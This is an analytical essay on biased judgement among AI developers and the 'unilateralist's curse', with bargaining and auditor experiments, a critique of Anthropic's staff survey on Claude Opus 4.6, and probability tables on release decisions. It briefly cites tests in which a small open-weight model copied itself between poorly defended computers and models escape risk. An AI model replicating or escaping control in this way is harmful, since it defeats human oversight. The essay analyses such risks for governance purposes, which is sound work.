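Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it. Babcock and colleagues report that negotiators who had heard about it expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves. In Spamann's study, half the students in two of the semesters saw a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", and the reminder made no detectable difference.

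Paying people for accuracy does little to stop them from favoring their own side. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) cites an experiment in which participants could earn 100 euros for accurately predicting a court's ruling. Their predictions still favored the side they had represented.

Babcock and colleagues had more success when they asked negotiators to list the weaknesses in their own case. Only one of 23 pairs then failed to settle, compared with nine of 26 pairs that had not made a list. The average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $21,800 to $4,700. But the method didn't work when other researchers tried it on practicing lawyers with real cases. Those researchers suggested that people with more invested in the outcome may resist it more. If so, it may also work poorly for AI companies,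 which have a lot invested in their own test results.

Amodei recommended something similar at a conference in September 2026. He said that when a rival has a safety incident, a company should examine its own record instead of attacking the rival, because "I'm sure we're not perfect" (Quiroz-Gutierrez). The bargaining experiments give some reason to think this would help, provided that people write down the weaknesses in their own record.

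### Auditors and hired advisers

An auditor is in much the same position as a company's safety team, since both judge whether the organization that pays them has met a standard. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems for which the rules had no clear answer. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

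That difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations, a second measure, did not differ significantly. But the conditions made bias less likely. The cases were hypothetical, nobody had to deal with a client, and the consent form included the words "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors had also recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and several worried about their reputations.

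In two further experiments, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. Afterwards the advisers gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned extra money if it was close to the estimate of independent experts, which was $14 million. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Because the valuations were private and accuracy earned them money, the advisers probably believed what they wrote.

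The advisers knew their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. By their own estimates, their role accounted for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups. In the second experiment, 57% bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', and only 25% were right.

How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Even those on a fixed fee, who gained nothing if their client got a better price, leaned toward the client. Working for one side may be enough to bias someone, so an AI company can't assume that its safety staff are neutral just because they have fixed salaries or no shares.

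Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning", because people stay biased after the role has ended and they no longer have a motive. They may have built a coherent story for their side and be unable to take it apart. The practical result for a borderline AI test is the same, but the bias might remain even if a company removed every financial incentive.

### Did the bankers believe their own story?

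Outsiders often assume that people in a dangerous industry secretly know the risks. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this for the 2008 financial crisis by studying people who worked in mortgage securitization, the business of bundling home loans into investments. If they had known that house prices were about to crash, we would expect them to have protected their own homes and savings.

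Cheng and colleagues took 400 midlevel managers and investors from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their home purchases and sales in public records. They compared this group with 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. Including the analysts helped rule out large bonuses as the only explanation for the purchases.

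Between 2004 and 2006, the securitization professionals increased their exposure to housing by buying second homes and moving into more expensive houses, and they did not sell before the crash. Over the whole decade, their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the other two groups. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they knew the crash was coming.

The study can't show why the professionals were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a careful, unbiased person with the same information might also have missed the bubble. The researchers could not see all of the professionals' finances, so some professionals may have protected themselves in other ways. And the professionals were not subprime borrowers, so their homes revealed little about what they thought of the riskiest loans. But Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives and false beliefs can reinforce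 each other, so paying people to sell mortgages may have helped convince them that mortgages were safe.

No equally good test exists for AI catastrophe. A banker who expected a crash could benefit by selling a house, but someone who expects AI to kill everyone can't gain much by selling anything. Ordinary financial choices therefore reveal little about that belief. The method might work for smaller dangers. If executives regularly sold shares shortly before their company disclosed a serious safety problem, that would suggest they had known more than they admitted.

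Cheng and colleagues mention the economist Roland Bénabou's 2013 model of groupthink as one explanation for false beliefs in finance. In the model, people who receive bad news about a shared project can either accept it or explain it away. Explaining it away spares them the pain of expecting failure but leads them to keep investing in the project.

Bénabou finds that denial is more likely to spread when it harms other people. If my colleagues' denial makes my future worse, the truth becomes more painful for me to accept, so I am more tempted to join them, whereas I can face the truth more easily if their denial benefits me. He also finds that in a hierarchy, both realism and delusion tend to spread downward from the leaders.

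In an AI company, an employee who accepted that a danger was real while everyone else pressed on would have to live with a threat they could not stop. The model predicts that this employee will be tempted to find reasons for optimism. It is a theory, though, and nobody has tested it on AI companies. (A bias shared across the industry would also affect what the group of developers does as a whole, which is a separate problem.)

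### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is the best-documented case of a developer relying on staff opinion to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. The threshold concerned automated AI research, which might speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had become too good for most of the relevant tests to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It had also surveyed staff about Claude Opus 4.5.

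METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, whose most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would therefore all have answered "Unlikely".

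Five of the 16 employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk. When Anthropic asked them to clarify, four chose "unlikely" and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic said these employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic originally reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

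Anthropic followed up only the five answers that implied more risk. Checking surprising answers is reasonable, and some of the five respondents may well have misunderstood the question. But if any of the other 11 had misunderstood it in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. Repeating a test only when its result is alarming is one-sided in the same way.

The wording may also have influenced people's answers. Employees read in the survey's title and opening line that it would help decide whether Anthropic could rule out the threshold, and the main question came under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered these minor problems. It was more worried about the coarse answers and about whether employees can judge AI's effect on their work, because experienced programmers in its 2025 research thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.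 Staff surveys can therefore exaggerate a model's abilities as well as understate them.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it needed other evidence to reach that conclusion, including its own tests and the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. The summaries METR saw gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees. Bias could easily enter through the survey procedure, but the survey does not show that bias changed the result.

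Mowshowitz reached a similar view when the model came out. He thought Anthropic was right to release it but that its process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next major model. He added that every other developer's system was worse. Outsiders can criticize this survey because Anthropic described it publicly and gave METR more details in private, and they would have found less to criticize at a company that published less.

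### Precautions that cost something

Anthropic and OpenAI both added expensive biological safeguards in 2025 even though the evidence was unclear, which suggests that developers do not always read borderline results in their own favor.

Meta delayed Muse even though Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown and the company was trying to catch up with its rivals. The delay counts against the idea that skeptical developers ignore bad news.

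How much the delay matters here depends on what Meta found, which is not public. If the problem would have driven customers away, Meta had a commercial reason to fix it, and the delay is weak evidence of how Meta would read an ambiguous result on biological weapons.

Precautions can also cost a company little. A filter that blocks a narrow set of biology questions annoys a few researchers, while withdrawing a model would cost far more. The best evidence against bias would be a developer giving up a lot of revenue because of a result it could plausibly have explained away. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack comes closer to this, but the attack was so public that OpenAI would have had difficulty explaining it away.

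### Who stays and who leaves

A company's staff can become more optimistic on average without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose 30 of 100 employees think a danger is serious, and half of those 30 resign. The worried share falls from 30% to about 18%, although nobody has changed their mind. A random survey of 16 employees would then include, on average, fewer than three worried people instead of about five.

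Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". In October Yoshua Bengio urged employees who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. If many follow his advice, the people who interpret the next borderline result will be less worried on average than those who interpreted the last one. Bengio may still be right, but this would be one of the drawbacks.

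Selection can work in the other direction too. Some people join a company because they are worried and hope to make it safer, and nonprofits that study AI risk probably attract even more worried people than the companies do. Spamann makes the same point about lawyers. Studies show that they are too optimistic about their own cases, but lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so we can't tell from these studies whether the work made them optimistic.

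To separate selection from motivated reasoning, someone would have to track the same employees' risk estimates over several years. If selection is responsible, individuals' estimates should stay roughly constant while the average falls as worried people leave. Motivated reasoning would make individuals less worried after they joined, perhaps especially before a major launch. The remedies also differ. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their case might reduce motivated reasoning, but it can't bring back the views of people who have left.

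### Accusations of self-interest

Each side in the debate accuses the other of holding convenient beliefs. Barmann (2026) argues in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* that Zuckerberg opposes a slowdown because it would stop Meta from catching up, and that his post on the subject was partly an advertisement for Muse.

The worried developers face a similar charge. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislation that Amodei proposed in November "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. LeCun has long accused the leading companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments will regulate their open-weight competitors out of existence.

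This charge deserves to be taken as seriously as the one against Zuckerberg. If every company slows down equally, the leaders keep their lead. Large companies can afford compliance staff that small ones can't, and customers who hear that a product is dangerously powerful also learn that it is powerful. Amodei has said that businesses are using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value AI could already provide. If so, Anthropic could keep growing for years with its current models, and a slowdown would cost it less than one might think.

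But almost everyone who knows enough to judge a borderline result has some stake in the answer, and their interests don't all favor the same answer. A frontier company that slows down gives up revenue from its next model, and the rules Amodei proposes would bind Anthropic too. LeCun has his own interests, because AMI Labs is betting on a different kind of AI and gains if investors think language models are a dead end. Safety researchers depend on funders who think the danger is real.

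Critics who make these accusations usually suggest that their opponents don't believe what they are saying, but the experiments with hired advisers, and the bankers who bought second homes, make sincere error look at least as likely. A motive also can't show that someone is wrong. AI may be dangerous even if Anthropic benefits from people thinking it is.

### What would show bias?

Spamann's law students were assigned their sides at random, so the difference between their predictions had to come from their roles. But nobody knew the correct probability that the government would win, so the experiment couldn't show which side was further from the truth, or whether one side was right. A gap between developers and their critics likewise wouldn't show which group was further from the truth.

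Forecasts that can be checked against results are more informative, because they show the direction of the error. In the Active Site trial, forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. They overestimated the risk, but they included superforecasters with no obvious stake, so self-interest is a poor explanation. Bias would be clearer if a group's forecasts repeatedly erred in the direction that served its interests.

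If small models still can't replicate autonomously at the end of 2026, people who took Anthropic's warning seriously should become slightly less worried. It would be a bad sign if they only moved the date and stayed just as alarmed. Likewise, skeptics should become more worried whenever a model does something they had said was far off.

One could also look at how developers have changed their thresholds, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on replication. A single change could have a good reason, but it would be much harder to defend a company that usually loosened thresholds shortly before its models reached them and seldom tightened any. Critics can be checked too, by looking at whether those who demanded a particular safety test accepted the result when a model passed or immediately asked for a harder test.

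The most direct method would be an experiment like the ones on auditors. A company could give its evaluators the record of a borderline test and tell a random half that the model was their company's own and the rest that it was a competitor's. If the first group rated the model as less dangerous, the evaluators' priors could not explain the whole difference unless they had reason to think their company's models were safer. The researchers could reduce that problem by giving both groups the same description of the model's safeguards and past results.

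A similar trial could test safety researchers. They would all read the same description of an experiment's methods, but half would learn that it had found a danger and half that it had found none. If they criticized the methods more harshly when the result was reassuring, that would be some evidence of bias toward alarm, though not conclusive, since a surprising result is a fair reason to recheck the methods. To separate bias from reasonable scrutiny, the researchers would have to rate the methods before learning the result, then say whether they wanted to change their rating.

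## Why can the least worried developer decide the outcome for everyone?

Some steps in AI development affect everyone as soon as a single developer takes them. If four of five companies decide not to publish the weights of a dangerous model but the fifth publishes them, the model still becomes public. The outcome then depends on the most optimistic company, and the most optimistic of several estimates is usually too optimistic. This can happen even if no developer is biased or selfish, although bias and selfishness make it worse.

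Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the group takes it too often, because the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field and nobody knows how much oil it holds, the company that overestimates the amount most will tend to win and pay too much.

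One example from Bostrom and colleagues is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two wild rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done this and had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A less clear example is the American magazine *The Progressive*, which worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the answer in 1979. About four governments had known the secret, and each had decided to keep it. The magazine's staff thought that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good, and Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the staff were right.

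### The chance that somebody makes the mistake

Suppose that N developers could each take a step whose true value to the world is V, meaning its benefits minus its harms. Nobody knows V. Each developer makes an estimate, which equals V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the step is harmful and each developer has a probability p of wrongly approving it, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore:

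P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that developers' errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the unit of value is roughly the size of a typical error. If a step has a true value of −1, a developer approves it only when it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. Each developer is therefore right about 84% of the time. But the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 49.9% with four developers, 57.8% with five, and 82.2% with ten.

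The average of five developers' estimates will probably be close to the truth, but the highest of the five will be too high by 1.16 standard deviations on average. With ten developers, it will be too high by 1.54. The least worried developer has the highest estimate and decides the outcome, so adding developers makes the deciding estimate less accurate even though it makes the average more accurate.

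Developers are much less likely to make this mistake when a step is clearly harmful. If V were −3 instead of −1, one of the five would go ahead less than 1% of the time. But the curse can still apply to catastrophes, because its strength depends on the size of the expected harm compared with the size of people's errors, and errors about AI risk can be very large. The two groups of forecasters in the adversarial collaboration ended up with estimates more than 160-fold apart, so at least one group was badly wrong.

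### Dangers for which one developer is enough

The curse applies most clearly when one developer's action alone causes all the damage. Uplift comes close to this case, because someone trying to make a biological weapon can choose the most helpful model available. Excellent safeguards at four companies offer little protection if a fifth provides the same help without safeguards.

This argument applies less well to autonomous replication. One escape could be enough for a catastrophe, but the chance of an escape depends on how many developers take the risk. If five developers each had a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping and spreading, the chance of at least one escape would be about 4.9%. If four of them kept their models contained, it would fall to 1%. The fifth developer would still endanger everyone, but the others' caution would have removed most of the risk.

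One developer's release can also change how the others judge their own models. Amazon's and Meta's thresholds for biological weapons compare a model with the tools already available. Once an unworried developer has published a model that helps with such weapons, a second developer can correctly say that its own model adds little. The first developer's mistake loosens the second's threshold in practice, even though the wording stays the same.

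Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the curse to AI development in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They expect even developers who try to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could build a frontier model, so 72 is much too high a value of N for most dangerous steps today. But N differs by step, and it rises as a step takes fewer resources. In the Palisade tests, a fairly small open-weight model copied itself between poorly defended computers, and many organizations could run such a test carelessly.

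### A bias that all developers share

So far, we have assumed that developers are as likely to be too cautious as too optimistic. But if they read borderline results in their own favor, their estimates will all tend to be too high. The table shows what happens to a step with a true value of −1 if everyone's estimate shifts by half a unit in the same direction.

| Number of developers | Everyone too cautious by 0.5 | No shared bias | Everyone too optimistic by 0.5 |
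|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 24.2% | 49.9% | 77.1% |
| 5 | 29.2% | 57.8% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 82.2% | 97.5% |

A shared optimistic bias of 0.5 roughly doubles a single developer's chance of wrongly approving the step, from 15.9% to 30.9%. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 57.8% to 84.2%. This bias is separate from the unilateralist's curse, but each makes the other more dangerous.

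The column on caution is relevant to the charge that worried developers exaggerate the danger. Even if all ten developers tended to overestimate the danger, one of them would still take this harmful step about half the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes in a footnote that the curse could sometimes be useful in a group like this, because it would offset the members' excessive caution.

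### Allowing for being the most optimistic

A rational developer should know about the curse and correct for it. Sensible bidders in an auction bid less than they think the item is worth, because winning suggests they guessed too high. Similarly, a developer about to act alone could treat the others' restraint as evidence that it has missed something.

Bostrom and colleagues raise this reply themselves and calculate how cautious such a developer should be. In their example, the true value of a step is as likely to be positive as negative, and it varies as much as the errors in the actors' estimates. If two actors could take the step, each should go ahead only when it estimates the value at 0.54 or more. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

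Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or harmful, and 15 developers independently form impressions of it, each with a 75% chance of being right. Each developer wants to go ahead only if the step is more likely to be good than harmful. If the step is harmful and they all follow their impressions, there is a 98.7% chance that at least one will take it.

Now suppose that one of these developers has a favorable impression and thinks more carefully:

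1. Its choice matters only if none of the other 14 acts, because otherwise the step happens anyway.
2. If the other 14 are following their impressions and none of them acts, all 14 must have unfavorable impressions.
3. Fourteen unfavorable impressions against one favorable one would make the odds about 1.6 million to one that the step is harmful, so the developer should hold back.
4. But if every developer reasons like this, nobody will act whatever they think. The others' restraint then reveals nothing about their impressions, and the developer might as well trust its own.

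In the stable outcome, each developer with a favorable impression goes ahead about 15% of the time. At that rate, the fact that the others held back is just enough evidence against going ahead to cancel out the developer's own impression, so a developer can't improve the expected result by going ahead more or less often. The table compares this with other ways of deciding.

| How the 15 developers decide | Chance of taking a harmful step | Chance of missing a good step |
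|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own impression | 98.7% | Almost zero |
| Each allows for being the most optimistic | About 43% | About 18% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | About 1.7% | About 1.7% |

Careful reasoning therefore cuts the chance of a harmful step by more than half. But if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, 15 careful developers acting separately still do slightly worse than one developer chosen at random. They make the wrong decision about 30% of the time on average, compared with 25% for the single developer. A majority vote does far better than either because it uses all 15 impressions, and at least eight must be wrong for the vote to be wrong. Developers acting separately can only guess what the others think.

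### Do AI companies reason this way?

A company could apply the same idea by demanding stronger evidence of safety when its rivals have held back, though no real company would pick a random number to decide whether to release a model. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigns on behalf of AI systems that might have morally important experiences, suggests applying the idea to timing, because the earlier someone acts compared with everyone else, the more likely they are to be acting too early. An AI company about to be the first to let a model improve itself could ask why nobody else had done it.

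Zuckerberg and Huang both want each AI company to slow down only when that company itself sees a problem. This amounts to telling developers to follow their own impressions, which is the rule that produces the unilateralist's curse.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes closer to the reasoning that would reduce this problem. Axios quotes him as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He is judging the whole industry, including his own company. But he does not say that OpenAI should be more cautious when its rivals hold back, and a company could accept his statement while trusting its own judgment about each release.

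Even a willing company would have trouble learning from its rivals' restraint. If a competitor has not released a model with some dangerous ability, it may have judged the release too risky, or it may not have built such a model yet. Only the first explanation is evidence of danger. A skeptical developer may also suspect, as LeCun does, that its rivals exaggerate the danger for selfish reasons, in which case it has little reason to treat their restraint as a warning.

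Experiments suggest that people only partly correct for the curse. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors and judges. Participants shared a goal but had different information about whether a step would serve it, and any one of them could impose the step on everyone. They usually imposed it too often, frequently when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

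Lewis and colleagues also found that people sometimes decline to act, even when acting looks like a good idea, because they dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome. This made them less likely to impose the step too often when only a few people could do so and they knew the stakes were high. Only a few companies can build frontier models, so the finding might apply to them. But a skeptical developer doesn't believe the stakes are high, so fear of responsibility will restrain it least.

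Companies can learn to correct for excessive optimism when they get regular feedback. The economist Caleb Cox describes the winner's curse as the most famous case of people failing to adjust their beliefs properly, but experienced firms in American federal auctions seem to bid quite rationally. A firm that keeps overpaying for oil fields loses money and can change its methods. AI developers can't learn about catastrophic risk this way, because the feedback would require repeated catastrophes.

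### Correlated errors, profit and repeated decisions

The 57.8% figure depends on the five developers making independent errors. But developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and use some of the same outside testers. If they all made the same error, five developers would be no more likely than one to take the harmful step, and the figure would fall to 15.9%. If half of the variation in their errors came from a shared source, the figure would be about 41%.

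Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting a less effective remedy. With independent errors, a majority of the five developers would wrongly approve the step about 3% of the time. If half of the variation came from a shared source, that would rise to about 11%. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* describes an extreme case where 90% of a population takes its opinion from the same guru, so a large majority reflects only one person's judgment. If five companies all relied on one flawed test for biological uplift, their agreement would likewise be no more reliable than that test.

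Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone cares only about the common good, whereas AI developers want to make money as well. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that companies earn back much of a frontier model's enormous cost in the few months after its release, so every week of delay hurts. If the expected profit were worth an extra 0.5 to each developer, five of them would take the harmful step 84.2% of the time, the same as with a shared optimistic bias of 0.5. But these developers would be making an accurate estimate and then adding their own gain to it, which is an incentive gap and not a belief gap. (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for yet another problem, a race in which the developers most afraid of catastrophe hurry because they don't trust their rivals to be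 safe.)

Developers also make this kind of decision many times. If five developers face three separate steps, each with a true value of −1, the chance of at least one mistake is 92.5%. A single developer that makes four such decisions has a 49.9% chance of making at least one mistake, the same as for four developers facing one decision.

Repeated release decisions are less dangerous when developers can undo their mistakes and learn from them. A company that regrets releasing a closed model can withdraw it, fix it and judge the next one better. Bostrom and colleagues think the unilateralist's curse still does some damage even then, because people waste resources on undoing bad decisions and may not notice the harm in time. But nobody can reliably withdraw published weights, and a company that declines to publish them this year may face the same choice next year with different staff.

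### When one pessimist has a veto

The curse works in reverse when every member of a group has to agree before it can do something. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group will block too many good things. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he is not released.

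Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can also decide an outcome for everyone, by vetoing a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would do good. In 2011, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would get in the way of peace talks.

Free action and unanimous consent are the two ends of a range, and a group can choose a rule in between. The table uses the same five developers and independent errors as before. The harmful step has a true value of −1 and the good step +1.

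| Approvals required | Chance of allowing the harmful step | Chance of blocking the good step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (anyone can act) | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 of 5 (anyone can veto) | 0.01% | 57.8% |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to allow a harmful step than to block a good one. Requiring four approvals instead of three makes the harmful step much less likely, but it also raises the chance of blocking the good step from 3.1% to 18.1%. If both kinds of step are equally common, this is worthwhile only for someone who thinks allowing a harmful step is more than about five times as bad. Many people would say that about biological weapons, but fewer about a slightly better coding assistant. Requiring unanimity for every AI release would probably keep a lot of useful medicine and software from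 the public.

Vetoes can also make red lines harder to adopt. If a treaty takes effect only once every country has ratified it, the government that supports it least can block it for everyone. A country whose leaders considered autonomous replication a remote danger could then let its own developers take the risk and stop the rest of the world from agreeing on a ban.

### Deferring to a shared decision

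Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who wants to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. One way to comply is to share information, but they accept that well-informed people often still disagree, as the forecasters did. Another is to correct for one's own optimism, but they doubt that most people can do the necessary reasoning.

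Their third suggestion is that people should defer to the group when they act, even if they still disagree with it. The slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". A skeptical developer could keep saying that the danger was remote while complying with a law, an institution's decision or the result of a vote.

In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Scientists who disagree about a danger can therefore still wait for a common decision, but the microbiologists waited only months and did not have investors who needed a return on billions of dollars.

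National laws would solve only part of the problem. If developers deferred to them, the unilateralist's curse would recur among countries, because the government most optimistic about a risky step would be the most likely to allow it. That step could endanger every country, which is a reason for international red lines even if no government is trying to beat the others.

A vote also raises the question of who should take part. Counting only those able to take the step would leave out anyone who had decided not to develop the ability because they thought it was dangerous. A vote among frontier AI companies, for example, would exclude researchers who refuse to build such systems, along with nearly everyone else the decision affects. If all the companies shared a large optimistic bias, most would vote the wrong way. A wider group would help only if its members had different biases and knew enough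 to judge.

The 2013 version of the paper also raises the concern that the principle could help groups that are already too powerful. If mafia bosses each stay in a cartel because the others want them to, the cartel lasts longer. AI companies that defer to one another might likewise agree on rules that protect their profits as well as the public, so a vote by the companies alone would be a poor substitute for a public institution.

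History seems to count against conformity too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* adds other examples, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who told fellow doctors to wash their hands, and argues that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress. It accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says people there already understand the possible harms. That argument is weak for AI, because developers disagree about the possible harms.

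Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past scholars may have deferred too much to authority, so the curse could have moved them closer to the right balance. The examples also differ from an AI release in how much harm a mistaken dissenter could do. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have wasted time washing their hands.

### Where institutions already deal with the curse

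In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most of everyday life. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further testing. Competitors may have seen the same molecule and rejected it, but many later stages exist to find any side effects. Likewise, most new businesses are bad ideas, yet a market economy benefits when people try them.

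The numbers support him where a later check exists. Suppose an independent reviewer, exactly as reliable as each developer, has to approve the step with a true value of −1. With five developers, the chance that the step goes ahead falls from 57.8% to about 9%. However, the reviewer would also block a good step with a value of +1 about 16% of the time. Such a system can tolerate a fairly optimistic developer, but only if the reviewer sees the model before the harm happens.

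Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and in 2016 he gave future AI as an example of all three. Societies have little experience of rare disasters, so people have to rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. Today's frontier developers still set many of their own limits and disagree about dangers that nobody has experienced.

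His advice to companies has held up less well. He argued that large technology firms should worry about the curse more than small ones, because a government would find it harder to ban a product that a huge number of people already used. That makes sense for an ordinary app. But once a small company publishes the weights of a model that can replicate itself or help with a weapon, a government can't get the weights back, even if it fines the company or closes it down.

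## Do red lines matter chiefly because they bind skeptical developers?

Some red lines matter chiefly because they bind skeptical developers, but not all do. A worried developer gives up little by refusing to help people make biological weapons, so it will usually refuse even if its rivals don't, and a prohibition is useful mainly for binding developers that see no danger. But a worried developer that limits how much its AI systems can improve themselves could lose its place among the leaders, so it would want to know that its rivals were accepting the same limit.

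Disagreement is only part of the problem. Even the developers that believe in the danger aren't holding back on their own, and several of them say they can't.

### What worried developers say about slowing down alone

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone (full text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). By the next day 1,224 people had signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

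Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how large the danger is. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed because he thinks the world is in a "deadly race" that no single company or country is willing to leave.

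The letter mostly reflects the views of worried employees. Almost 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI was notably absent.

Anthropic had made a similar argument in June, saying that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who was in the lead. A real slowdown, it said, would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. That would be hard because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" (Quartz (2026)). OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than companies acting alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

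In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) separates the steps one company can take alone from those that call for joint action. Anthropic committed immediately to giving outside evaluators access. But he wants companies in democratic countries to limit the speed of AI progress together, with government support, before or alongside any coordination with authoritarian countries. He says that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom", and that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

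In November he added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

Anthropic is therefore acting alone on measures that barely slow it down, and asking for coordination on measures that could make it lose the lead. A company with an assurance gap would behave this way.

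### Reasons to doubt this account

A company with no intention of slowing down could also say that it can't slow down alone. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarks that Amodei is very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's June proposal was "a genuine call to slow down" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark blames companies for stalling laws that might have prevented the race (Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*).

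If these critics are right, the problem is an incentive gap. One could test this by offering the companies an agreement that binds all of them and that each can verify. A company with only an assurance gap would sign and comply, while one with an incentive gap would try to avoid its terms. No such agreement exists yet, and the companies' statements alone can't show which gap they have.

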